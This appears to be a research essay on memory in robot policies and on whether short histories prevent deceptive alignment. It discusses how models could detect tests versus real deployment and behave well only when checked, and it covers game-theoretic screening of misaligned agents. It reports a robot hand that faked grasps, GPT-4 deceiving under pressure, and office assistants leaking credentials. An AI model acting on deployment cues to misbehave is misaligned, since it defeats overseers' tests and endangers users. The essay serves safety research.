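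A record of past actions could show that the arm has made the same movement three times, or that it has repeatedly tried to close on a mug, but it contains nothing about tape marks, tablecloths or people. It could still hold indirect traces of a changed environment, since a robot with worn gripper pads would make more corrections than usual. However, the policy would have to distinguish those corrections from ordinary mistakes without past images showing what caused them.

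### A planner with a memory and a controller without one

In many two-level robots, only the planner has a memory. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, studied systems in which Google's Gemini 2.5 models send short commands to Gemini Robotics On-Device. The controller receives the command and the current observation. In their standard setting, the planner issues a new command every eight seconds. Leaving out the details of how the memory is stored, the combined policy is

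$$\pi(a \mid \text{past}, g) = \sum_{l} \pi_{\text{controller}}(a \mid o_t, l)\;\pi_{\text{planner}}(l \mid \text{past}, g),$$

where the sum runs over all possible commands $l$. The past enters only through the planner, so the command is the controller's only link to it. If the current observation is the same in a test and in a home, the arm's next movement can't differ between them more than the planner's commands do. But one changed command is enough. A planner that saw a clipboard a minute ago could still send a different command now, and the memoryless controller would carry it out.

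This arrangement is popular because it raises success rates. In simulation, Hu and colleagues' best system succeeded on 67% of multi-step tasks, compared with 25% for the controller alone. A real two-armed robot put 12 of 15 pieces of fruit on the right plates with a planner and 3 of 15 without one.

Giving the planner more history barely changed its success on multi-step tasks, which was 59.9% with one step of history and 59.0% with the whole episode. This is probably because the tasks took place on a table where everything relevant was visible. The longer history could still help a planner notice a test, because signs of a test could appear in information that the task doesn't require.

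The planners are general-purpose models with broad knowledge of the world, very likely including how laboratories test robots. Hu and colleagues note that training such a model on robot actions often damages its ability to reason. If so, the planner is more likely than the part trained on actions to connect a clipboard with an evaluation. SayDo's models had a similar role, choosing commands for a simulated arm, and they voiced suspicion in words as they did so.

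Text that engineers add to help the planner can also help it distinguish simulation from the real world. Hu and colleagues got their best simulated results by giving the planner text describing which objects were touching, taken directly from the simulator. On the real robot, the planner instead received object positions estimated from camera images. A planner with information about this difference could recognise the simulator from the wording of its input, without any history.

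Du and colleagues built SERA, a planning system for tasks that depend on the past. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to direct a version of π0.5 whose weights stay fixed. In each round, GPT-5.6 receives some recent images, the previous command and a written record of progress, outcomes and remaining uncertainties. It judges whether the last command worked, updates the record and chooses the next command. On a real robot, SERA succeeded in 41 of 48 trials, while π0.5 alone succeeded in 4.

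Even a planner with a very long context may therefore have few past images available. Beyond those, it remembers only what it wrote down. SERA's record can include uncertainty as well as progress, so a remark that the scene looks staged would fit there more naturally than in MEM's notes about bowls and plates. Du and colleagues don't report any such remark.

### Memory that survives the episode

To recognise a repeated trial, a robot needs a memory that survives the reset. Hu and colleagues tested one in the form of text. They ran a system on a task ten times, had a language model summarise the results in two or three short points, and gave the points to the planner for later attempts. They compared this with summaries from within the current episode:

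| Summary given to the planner | Short tasks | Multi-step tasks | Tasks with indirect instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Last step | 74.6% | 52.6% | 72.8% |
| Current episode | 71.7% | 50.1% | 75.7% |
| Ten earlier episodes | 79.5% | 60.0% | 80.3% |

Only the summary of earlier episodes helped on all three kinds of task. The gain on multi-step tasks is uncertain, because the same paper gives 58.2% for what seems to be the same system without a summary. Against that figure, the improvement would be under two percentage points instead of nearly eight. The other two columns don't have this discrepancy.

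The points described which commands the controller could carry out reliably. They might therefore allow the planner to detect that someone had run this task before, but they would provide little information about what those runs looked like. A summary of the controller's abilities did not include details such as the starting position of each object.

SERA also learns from earlier episodes, but through written instructions and rules for the planner. It keeps these between episodes and clears its record of progress. Before the final test, other AI agents study failed rollouts and revise the instructions, which raised success on RoboMME from 44.4% to 51.4%. Some revisions correct misunderstandings about the simulator, so the instructions could contain hints that they came from one. The instructions stay fixed during the test, and no information from one trial reaches the next.

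The robot fleets described at the start carry information between episodes in another way, by retraining the model's weights on their own rollouts. This affects how deployed robots later behave. But the weights blend thousands of episodes, so a policy would have difficulty using them to tell that yesterday's table looked exactly like today's.

How much a lasting memory reveals depends on its level of detail. In the earlier example, the mug stands in one of ten places, always the same one in the laboratory and a random one each evening at home. If the robot remembers the exact place from one earlier episode, the distance between the two settings is 0.9. If its notes record only whether the mug stood on the left or right half of the table, with five places in each, the distance falls to 0.5, because two laboratory trials always match, but so do half of all pairs of evenings at home. If the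 notes record only that the robot put the mug away, the distance is 0.

More episodes can make up for coarse notes. If the notes record only the left or right half in each of five episodes, all five will match by chance at home one time in 16, and the distance rises to 0.94. A summary has to omit the position altogether to remove this cue.

Robot developers say they want longer memory. Torne and colleagues want future versions of MEM to remember across weeks, months or years of deployment. Physical Intelligence imagines a user who asks for dinner at six and a clean house every Wednesday, which would require the robot to keep track of a plan for days or weeks. Such a robot would have a record of ordinary life in one household, which would be strong evidence that it was deployed.

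It would also make an empty memory a likely sign of testing. Suppose household robots have their notes cleared every 300 episodes, while engineers clear the notes before every trial. The robot starts with an empty memory in every trial but in one of every 300 household episodes. The distance between the settings is at least about 0.997, even if the rooms look identical. Engineers could avoid this by testing robots with realistic notes from earlier episodes, much as Alt began each hazardous task with ordinary chores.

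### Which memories people can read

Written notes are the easiest memory to inspect, but they may not contain everything the robot remembers. MEM's controller also has video, so an engineer who reads only the notes would miss whatever the video encoder carried forward. In Dong and colleagues' wine-pouring experiment, the activations for the two pours differed even when the written sentence was the same.

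Stored images are easy to inspect, though an engineer can't tell from an image alone which part of it the policy uses. Learned tokens are harder to inspect because they can't be read directly. An engineer can see when they change, as in μVLA, or train a probe to look for a particular fact.

The third and fourth columns of the table below describe the designs and their test results. The last two are inferences from how each design works. Nobody has tested whether robots with any of these memories show signs of recognising a trial.

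| Design | Span | What it keeps | What it helped with in tests | What else it could reveal | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEM, video | 5 s, later up to 54 s | Traces of recent frames and joint states | Failed grasps, time spent on a step | A rescue, slipping objects | Only the original frames |
| MEM, notes | Up to 15 minutes | Text about the task so far | Completed steps, open doors | Little outside the task | Yes |
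| MemER | Earlier in the episode | Selected frames | Tasks that depend on the past | Any test cue in a selected frame | Yes |
| MemoryWAM | Whole episode | First two and last four frames, eight tokens per past frame | Hidden blocks, button presses | An engineer at the start, elapsed time | The frames, but not the tokens |
| μVLA | Whole episode, but recall fades | 64 learned tokens | Colours and shapes seen earlier | A sudden change of scene | Only when they change |
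| LaMem-VLA | Current episode, 16 entries per store | Averaged visual and action features | Simulated tasks with little need for memory | Brief, unusual events | No |
| Mem4Act | Current episode | 512 learned tokens | Past events, hidden objects | Facts that resemble its training questions | Partly, by asking questions |
| ActMem-VLA | Current episode | A condensed record of actions | Repetitions, stages of a task | Unusual numbers of corrections | The actions, but not the condensed record |
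| SERA, record of progress | Current episode | Text about progress, outcomes and doubts | Tasks that depend on the past | Any suspicion the planner writes down | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues' summaries | Ten earlier episodes | Two or three points about the controller's abilities | Choosing commands that work | That someone has run the task before | Yes |

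## Does a short history prevent deceptive alignment?

A robot that forgets almost everything within seconds seems a poor candidate for deceiving its testers. The argument behind that impression has four premises:

1. A deceptively aligned robot acts differently on occasions when nobody checks its behaviour.
2. To do that, it has to recognise those occasions.
3. It can't recognise them from the current observation alone.
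4. A VLA receives little more than the current observation.

If all four are true, a short history prevents deceptive alignment in VLAs. But the third is false for some kinds of test, and the fourth leaves out several ways information reaches a robot.

### Would a deceptive robot have to act differently?

In practice it might never do so. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines models that perform well in training so that they, or other AIs, will have more power later. A very cautious model of this kind might keep doing useful work while it waits for a clear enough opportunity that never comes. Premise 1 is therefore safer as a claim about what the robot would do if such an opportunity came up, and in that form it is nearly true by definition.

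A robot can also mislead people while they are watching. Kovařík and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that researchers trained, using human feedback, to grasp an object. It learned only to look as if it was grasping it. This behavior didn't require the hand to detect whether it was being checked, and it doesn't obviously require memory. A short history therefore offers no protection against it, though it isn't deceptive alignment, because it involves no goal beyond a good rating.

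### Recognising real use

"Recognise" in premise 2 doesn't have to involve understanding what a test is. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. They also describe an experiment with digital organisms, in which researchers tried to prevent fast replication by checking the rate in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except those. A robot, too, would only have to respond to some feature that correlates with whether it is being tested.

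Most research asks whether a model can recognise a test. A 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness*, argues that the opposite ability is more dangerous. The two differ in which observations are rare. For an observation $o$,

$$\text{evaluation awareness: } P(o \mid \text{deployment}) \approx 0, \qquad \text{deployment awareness: } P(o \mid \text{test}) \approx 0.$$

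Evaluation awareness has to be nearly complete before it makes tests worthless, because a misaligned model that relied on it would fail every test it didn't recognise. Deployment awareness can undermine tests even when it is rare. If a misaligned model is confident that it is in real use in only 1% of high-stakes situations, its good behaviour in tests reveals little about what it would do in that 1%, even if it can't identify any tests. The post's second condition is that the model can reason about its own position well enough to anticipate both testing and deployment.

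The child at the kitchen table in the earlier example fits this description. Such frames were rare, but one was enough to reveal deployment.

Kovařík and colleagues analyse a similar case in which the agent has no memory between inputs. Each input either contains no information about whether the agent is in a test or in deployment, or contains a clue that could appear in only one of them. If deployment inputs are likely enough to contain a clue, tests can become completely uninformative about a misaligned agent, however many are run. If test inputs often contain a clue but deployment inputs rarely do, more tests can still help. This is the clearest theoretical counterexample to the four-premise argument, because a misaligned agent can pass the tests even without memory.

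More realistic tests reduce evaluation awareness but may not reduce deployment awareness. According to the post, preventing deployment awareness in a model that reasons perfectly about its position would require a matching test for every situation the model meets in deployment. Developers could prevent it only by restricting what the model observes, testing on an unrealistic scale, or using a less capable model. A short observation window is one such restriction. It removes signs of real use that appear over a sequence of observations, such as a week of family dinners, but not those visible in a single image, such as a child.

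### Are "test" and "deployment" the right categories?

The post concedes that a strategic model would care less about these labels than about whether an action could backfire and how much it would achieve. In a reply published with the post, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's work on the subject goes further and doubts that deployment awareness needs its own name. A model might respond to being monitored or to being at a particular institution, so developers who measured a list of separate kinds of awareness and found none could become falsely confident.

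OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, defines "metagaming" as reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario a model has been given. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in training, a test or deployment. They report an experiment that pushed the activations of versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, along a direction meant to separate evaluation from deployment. The effect varied between tests, and in some cases pushing in either direction removed the bad behaviour. They conclude that "eval vs deployment" is the wrong concept, at least for this model.

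They also looked for metagaming in real use and found it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment. This is mild evidence against deployment awareness in those models, although it covers only what the models put into words.

Carlsmith argued in 2023 that what matters is whether a model can escape human control and the threat of having its goals modified, and can reliably recognise that it can. This differs from whether the model is in training or deployment, because a model could escape human control during training, and a deployed model may still have its weights changed.

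Robot fleets illustrate the objection. If a household robot's episodes become training data, the robot is still under some oversight in a real home, because what it does there may affect its later weights. A laboratory trial whose recording nobody reviews might be less closely supervised. So the robot in premise 2 would need to respond to signs of weak oversight, and a single image of an empty room is poor evidence of that.

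A policy may not even need to tell training from deployment. If it misbehaves at the same low rate everywhere, a limited number of tests can miss the misbehaviour. Game theorists have worked out how much misbehaviour could remain in that case, using a model discussed below.

### What reaches a robot without a history

Premise 3 fails whenever a single image is enough to tell the two settings apart. Wei and colleagues' probes could identify the simulator from policies that probably received two observations at a time. Similarly, *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, separated test prompts from real ones and correctly classified existing safety tests as tests. A prompt is a single input, so the model needed no record of earlier conversations.

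The premise that a short history keeps a model from telling training from deployment is more plausible for trials on a real robot in a realistic kitchen. The remaining evidence of a trial may be that the robot keeps starting from the same positions and the same person always rescues it, which a single frame can't show. Nobody has measured how much evidence a single frame from such a kitchen still contains. To recognize deployment, though, the robot would only need to occasionally see something that no laboratory stages, and homes probably provide plenty of such sights.

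Premise 4 is true of many controllers' observation windows, but other inputs also shape what a robot does. Any general knowledge of robot testing that a VLA has picked up from the web is stored in its weights, so resetting its memory does not erase it. The robot would need only a cue from the camera to apply that knowledge.

Prompts and planners can also give a controller information that its short observation history lacks. A label that engineers use only in trial prompts would identify a trial, and a planner with a longer history can pass its conclusions to a memoryless controller in a single command.

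A defender of premise 4 could reply that these routes are more limited than they seem. Weights that are the same in tests and in use can't by themselves indicate which is under way. Engineers write the prompts and can keep them constant, and they can log the planner's commands. This is a good reply for a single-model robot with fixed weights and a standard prompt. It is weaker for a two-level robot, because engineers may not be able to tell from a log of ordinary commands why the planner chose them.

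### Planning without a memory

A short observation window also makes sustained planning difficult, which is a separate reason to doubt that today's controllers are deceptively aligned. Even if a controller recognised that its behaviour was not being checked, it would still have to plan how to use the opportunity.

Carlsmith points out that a scheming model must do extra reasoning to conclude that performing well in training serves its later goals, and to keep checking whether the time has come to act differently. Carlsmith's rough calculation assumes a network with 1,000 layers that can perform just under 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If reaching the conclusion about training takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of them. A model with some form of memory could avoid repeating that reasoning every time.

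A memoryless controller can't carry the conclusion forward, so it would have to reach it again for every action chunk. It also has fewer steps available. At Carlsmith's rate of about ten steps per layer, the 33 layers that Lu and colleagues probed in OpenVLA would allow about 330 steps, and the same reasoning would take up 3% of them. Carlsmith warns that the original figures are a toy calculation, and this extension is cruder still. But it suggests that the reasoning would take up relatively more of a small network's capacity, which training pushes the network to use for movement.

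Imitation also puts little pressure on such a controller to acquire long-term goals. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period whose consequences training pressures the model to optimize, which need not match one attempt at a task. When a VLA learns only by copying recorded chunks, the results of the arm's movements don't affect training. A goal of getting something done next month would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps the backbone's earlier training.

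A model could still learn to act differently in deployment as a reflex, without planning to. The diesel cars that cheated on emissions tests did no planning on the road, because engineers had planned the cheating beforehand. A planner that keeps written notes could also reason once and store its conclusion. The doubt about planning therefore applies most strongly to a single memoryless network trained by imitation, and much less to a robot directed by a large language model.

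### A model in which forgetting helps

Forgetting can also be a deliberate safety measure. Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they have learned, but *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes that designers can build AI agents to forget. It includes a game in which giving one player a perfect memory leaves both players worse off. Tewolde and colleagues point out that safety tests in simulation depend on the agent being unable to tell the simulation from the real world.

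Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, show how forgetting can make such tests informative. A principal, such as a robot company, wants an agent to do a task with one good and one bad action. For the kitchen robot, the good action might be putting a knife in a drawer and the bad one leaving it within a child's reach. The agent is either aligned or misaligned, and the principal can't tell which. Their payoffs are:

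| Outcome | Principal and aligned agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed, good action | $G$ | −1 |
| Deployed, bad action | −1 | $R$ |
| Not deployed | 0 | 0 |

$G$ and $R$ are positive numbers. The misaligned agent would rather stay on the shelf than do the good action in deployment, which Chen and colleagues chose as a worst case. The game then runs as follows:

1. The principal chooses a number of tests, $N$, and a rule for deciding whether to deploy the agent.
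2. Chance determines the agent's type. The agent knows its type, but the principal doesn't.
3. The agent goes through $N$ simulated copies of the task and forgets each one afterwards.
4. The principal applies the rule to the results.
5. If the principal deploys the agent, it faces the real task, which looks exactly like the tests.

The agent knows these rules, or can infer them. It doesn't know whether the current episode is a test or the real task, or how many episodes came before it. All the episodes belong to one information set, so the agent has to take the good action with the same probability, $\gamma$, in each.

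If the agent could tell tests from deployment, both types would pass and the tests would be worthless. Without that knowledge, an aligned agent still always takes the good action, but a misaligned one faces a conflict. Suppose the principal deploys only after a perfect record. If the misaligned agent always takes the bad action, it never gets deployed and receives 0. If it always takes the good action, it gets deployed and receives −1. Its average payoff is

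$$\gamma^N\,[R-(R+1)\gamma],$$

where $\gamma^N$ is the chance of passing every test and the bracket is the average payoff once deployed. This is highest at

$$\gamma^* = \frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}.$$

With $R = 9$ and even odds that the agent is misaligned, the formula gives these results:

| Tests | Good actions by a misaligned agent | Chance that it passes every test | Chance that an agent with a perfect record is misaligned |
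|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 31% |
| 5 | 75% | 24% | 19% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% | 12% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The third column shows what Chen and colleagues call the screening effect, in which more tests separate the two types more reliably. The second column shows the disciplining effect. A misaligned agent that passes ten tests still does the right thing 82% of the time in deployment, because it doesn't know that it has been deployed. This rate can't rise above $R/(R+1)$, here 90%, because above that the agent would prefer not to be deployed.

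A principal could create similar uncertainty for an agent with a perfect memory by choosing the number of tests at random. This works only if the principal is bound to follow the plan. If the principal can reconsider, it fails, because at the last possible episode a misaligned agent knows it must be in deployment and takes the bad action. A principal who expects this will deploy the agent only if it seemed trustworthy before any test. With a forgetful agent, screening works even if the principal can reconsider.

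Kovařík and colleagues work through a less extreme case, a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. A misaligned assistant gains from writing insecure code and is indifferent between writing secure code and not being deployed. In this case, forgetting limits the damage but doesn't reliably expose the assistant. If the assistant can't tell tests from real tasks, its best policy gives it a 63% chance of getting caught, and if it isn't caught, it writes about ten pieces of insecure code in the 10,000 real tasks. More tests would reduce the amount of insecure code but hardly change the chance of catching the assistant.

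### Where a real robot departs from the model

Chen and colleagues let the agent have some information about whether it is being tested or deployed. Screening still works, given enough tests, as long as every signal the agent could receive in deployment also has some minimum chance of appearing in a test. This means the agent must lack deployment awareness in the strict sense defined above. For example, screening can still work if a tablecloth is more common in homes than in tests, because the agent will sometimes see one in a test. It can fail if children appear in homes but never in tests, because seeing a child would tell the agent that it is deployed.

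The number of tests needed can also become impractical. If a sight common in homes appears in one test in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Simulated trials could reach that number, but they use rendered images. Trials on a real robot would take years.

The paper closes with three conditions that a task should meet, and a household robot strains all of them:

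- **Engineers can simulate the task well enough.** A mock kitchen would have to match the variety of real homes.
- **Engineers can judge the result.** A plate may look clean and still carry bacteria. In the version of the model that Kovařík and colleagues consider, a misaligned agent can choose an action that looks good to the evaluator, and a perfect test record then means much less.
- **The action matters only in deployment.** A mug dropped in a laboratory trial really breaks. In a fleet that learns from its rollouts, a trial can also change how the robot behaves later.

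Even after a robot's memory is erased, changes it made to the room, such as a wet dish rack or a displaced chair, may reveal an earlier trial, which would break the assumption that the agent can't respond to its own past. Retraining between the test and deployment creates another gap, because the deployed robot then differs slightly from the one that passed. Chen and colleagues leave retraining to later work.

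The model may differ most from real VLAs in how its agent makes decisions. In the model, forgetting restrains a misaligned agent because the agent weighs the chance of being caught against the gain from misbehaving. A VLA that imitates demonstrations doesn't choose its probabilities that way. A short history can still prevent it from using sequence cues, but there is no reason to expect the restraint that the model predicts. A language-model planner that reasons about consequences would fit the theory better, but planners are the part of the robot that developers are most eager to give memory.

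### Memory as a risk and as a safeguard

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, makes a general case for caution about episodic memory, which is memory of particular events the agent took part in rather than general facts. An agent that deceives people over a long period has to keep track of what it did and what it told them. A record of past episodes might also let it learn when safety audits tend to happen and what they contain.

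As early evidence, DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4 was pressured to act illegally in a simulation. The model deceived strategically about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. However, a scratchpad is only a crude memory, and the extra deception may have come from having more room to think. DeChant also proposes that a model without episodic memory can have only very limited situational awareness. This is true of a robot's awareness of its own past, but a robot can still recognise where it is now from cues in a single frame.

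Some of the risks involve no deception. DeChant imagines a household robot that watches its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. Later, when someone asks it to bake cookies, it walks into the neighbour's flat because it never understood that the owner had asked permission. A robot that remembers what happens in a home could also let one household member spy on another.

Yet memory could make robots easier to supervise. A robot may work for hours where nobody is watching, and a reliable record would let people see what it did and begin to explain why. DeChant adds that an agent's own history is unusually easy to control. Unlike facts about the world, which are all over the internet, a record of what a robot did may exist only in its memory, where people can withhold or delete it.

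DeChant proposes four principles for an agent's memories: people should be able to interpret them, people should be able to add or delete them, they should be separable from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit them after they form. Current robot designs meet these principles unevenly. MEM's written notes satisfy the first three fairly well but conflict with the fourth, because the planner keeps rewriting them. μVLA's learned tokens are easy to clear but hard to interpret. When a fleet learns by retraining its weights, nobody can cleanly remove what it learned on one particular evening.

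### How safety changes as memories accumulate

An experiment on language-model agents suggests that harmless memories can make an agent less safe even if it has no hostile goal. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues gave AI office assistants a growing record of routine work. At intervals they froze the memory, ran the same 40 requests against it without saving the results, and repeated each request with no memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the answer was unsafe with memory but safe without it, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had stored.

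Comparing frozen memories on fixed requests matters because the work itself can become riskier over time. When the researchers ran an assistant through a real mailbox from the energy company Enron, violations rose as the company approached collapse, whether or not the assistant had memory.

Violations caused by memory still tended to rise with the requests held fixed. Designs that searched broadly through a long history reached violation rates of about 30–50% on two artificial sets of office records, one for a medical practice and one for a university. The rate for a short-term memory that favoured recent events stayed flat, often at 10–20%. The researchers chose requests likely to cause trouble, so these rates don't estimate how often such assistants fail in ordinary work. Rates on randomly chosen requests were lower but also rose.

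Shuffling the order of past events left most of the upward trend in place, so the accumulated content mattered more than its order. Summaries caused some of the errors. In one example, an assistant had condensed two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

A second experiment is closer to robots because the agents acted on files and software instead of only writing replies. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested seven combinations of models and software on 20 routine tasks that involved files containing passwords or similar credentials. With no added history, none of the seven exposed a credential. After 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless work history, each exposed one in 10–35% of the tasks. No agent ever flagged the problem. The increase wasn't always steady, and 10% is only two tasks, but the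 rate rose for all seven.

Short histories leave less stored material to misuse, so these results support them for a reason unrelated to deception. The results also show how a readable memory can help. Before an office assistant answered, a monitor examined what the assistant had retrieved. The monitor caught 97–98% of the violations caused by memory, but it also raised many false alarms.

### Testing a robot with the memory it will have in use

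Al-Tawaha and colleagues conclude that a single snapshot can't establish the safety of an agent with memory. They studied language-model agents, so applying this to robots is an inference, but the reasoning carries over. A robot that starts every trial with an empty memory isn't in the state it will be in after six months in a home. In the credentials experiment, engineers who tested only without the added history would have found no failures.

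The same method could be used to test robots. Engineers would copy the memories of robots that had worked in homes for a day, a month and a year, load each copy into a test robot, and run identical trials. They would also test an empty memory for comparison, and after each trial they would discard whatever the robot had stored during it. This keeps the trials comparable and prevents the robot from building up the record of past audits that worries DeChant.

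Chen and colleagues mention a variant of their scheme in which an agent keeps its memory for a while, and the principal then pauses it and runs several copies from that point. Every copy remembers the same past, so if one returns to the home and the others go into tests, none can tell from its memories which situation it is in. This variant would preserve much of the benefit of forgetting.

A robot might recognise a test by comparing the room with its memory. If it remembers green cupboards and a dog, it would find neither in a white laboratory kitchen, so a realistic memory could make the test easier to recognise than an empty one. Engineers could rebuild each kitchen to match the robot's memory, which is expensive, or edit the memory to match the laboratory, but then they would not be testing the memory that the robot will use. They could also run the trial in the family's kitchen, where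 the memory and the room agree, but a mistake with a knife could hurt someone.
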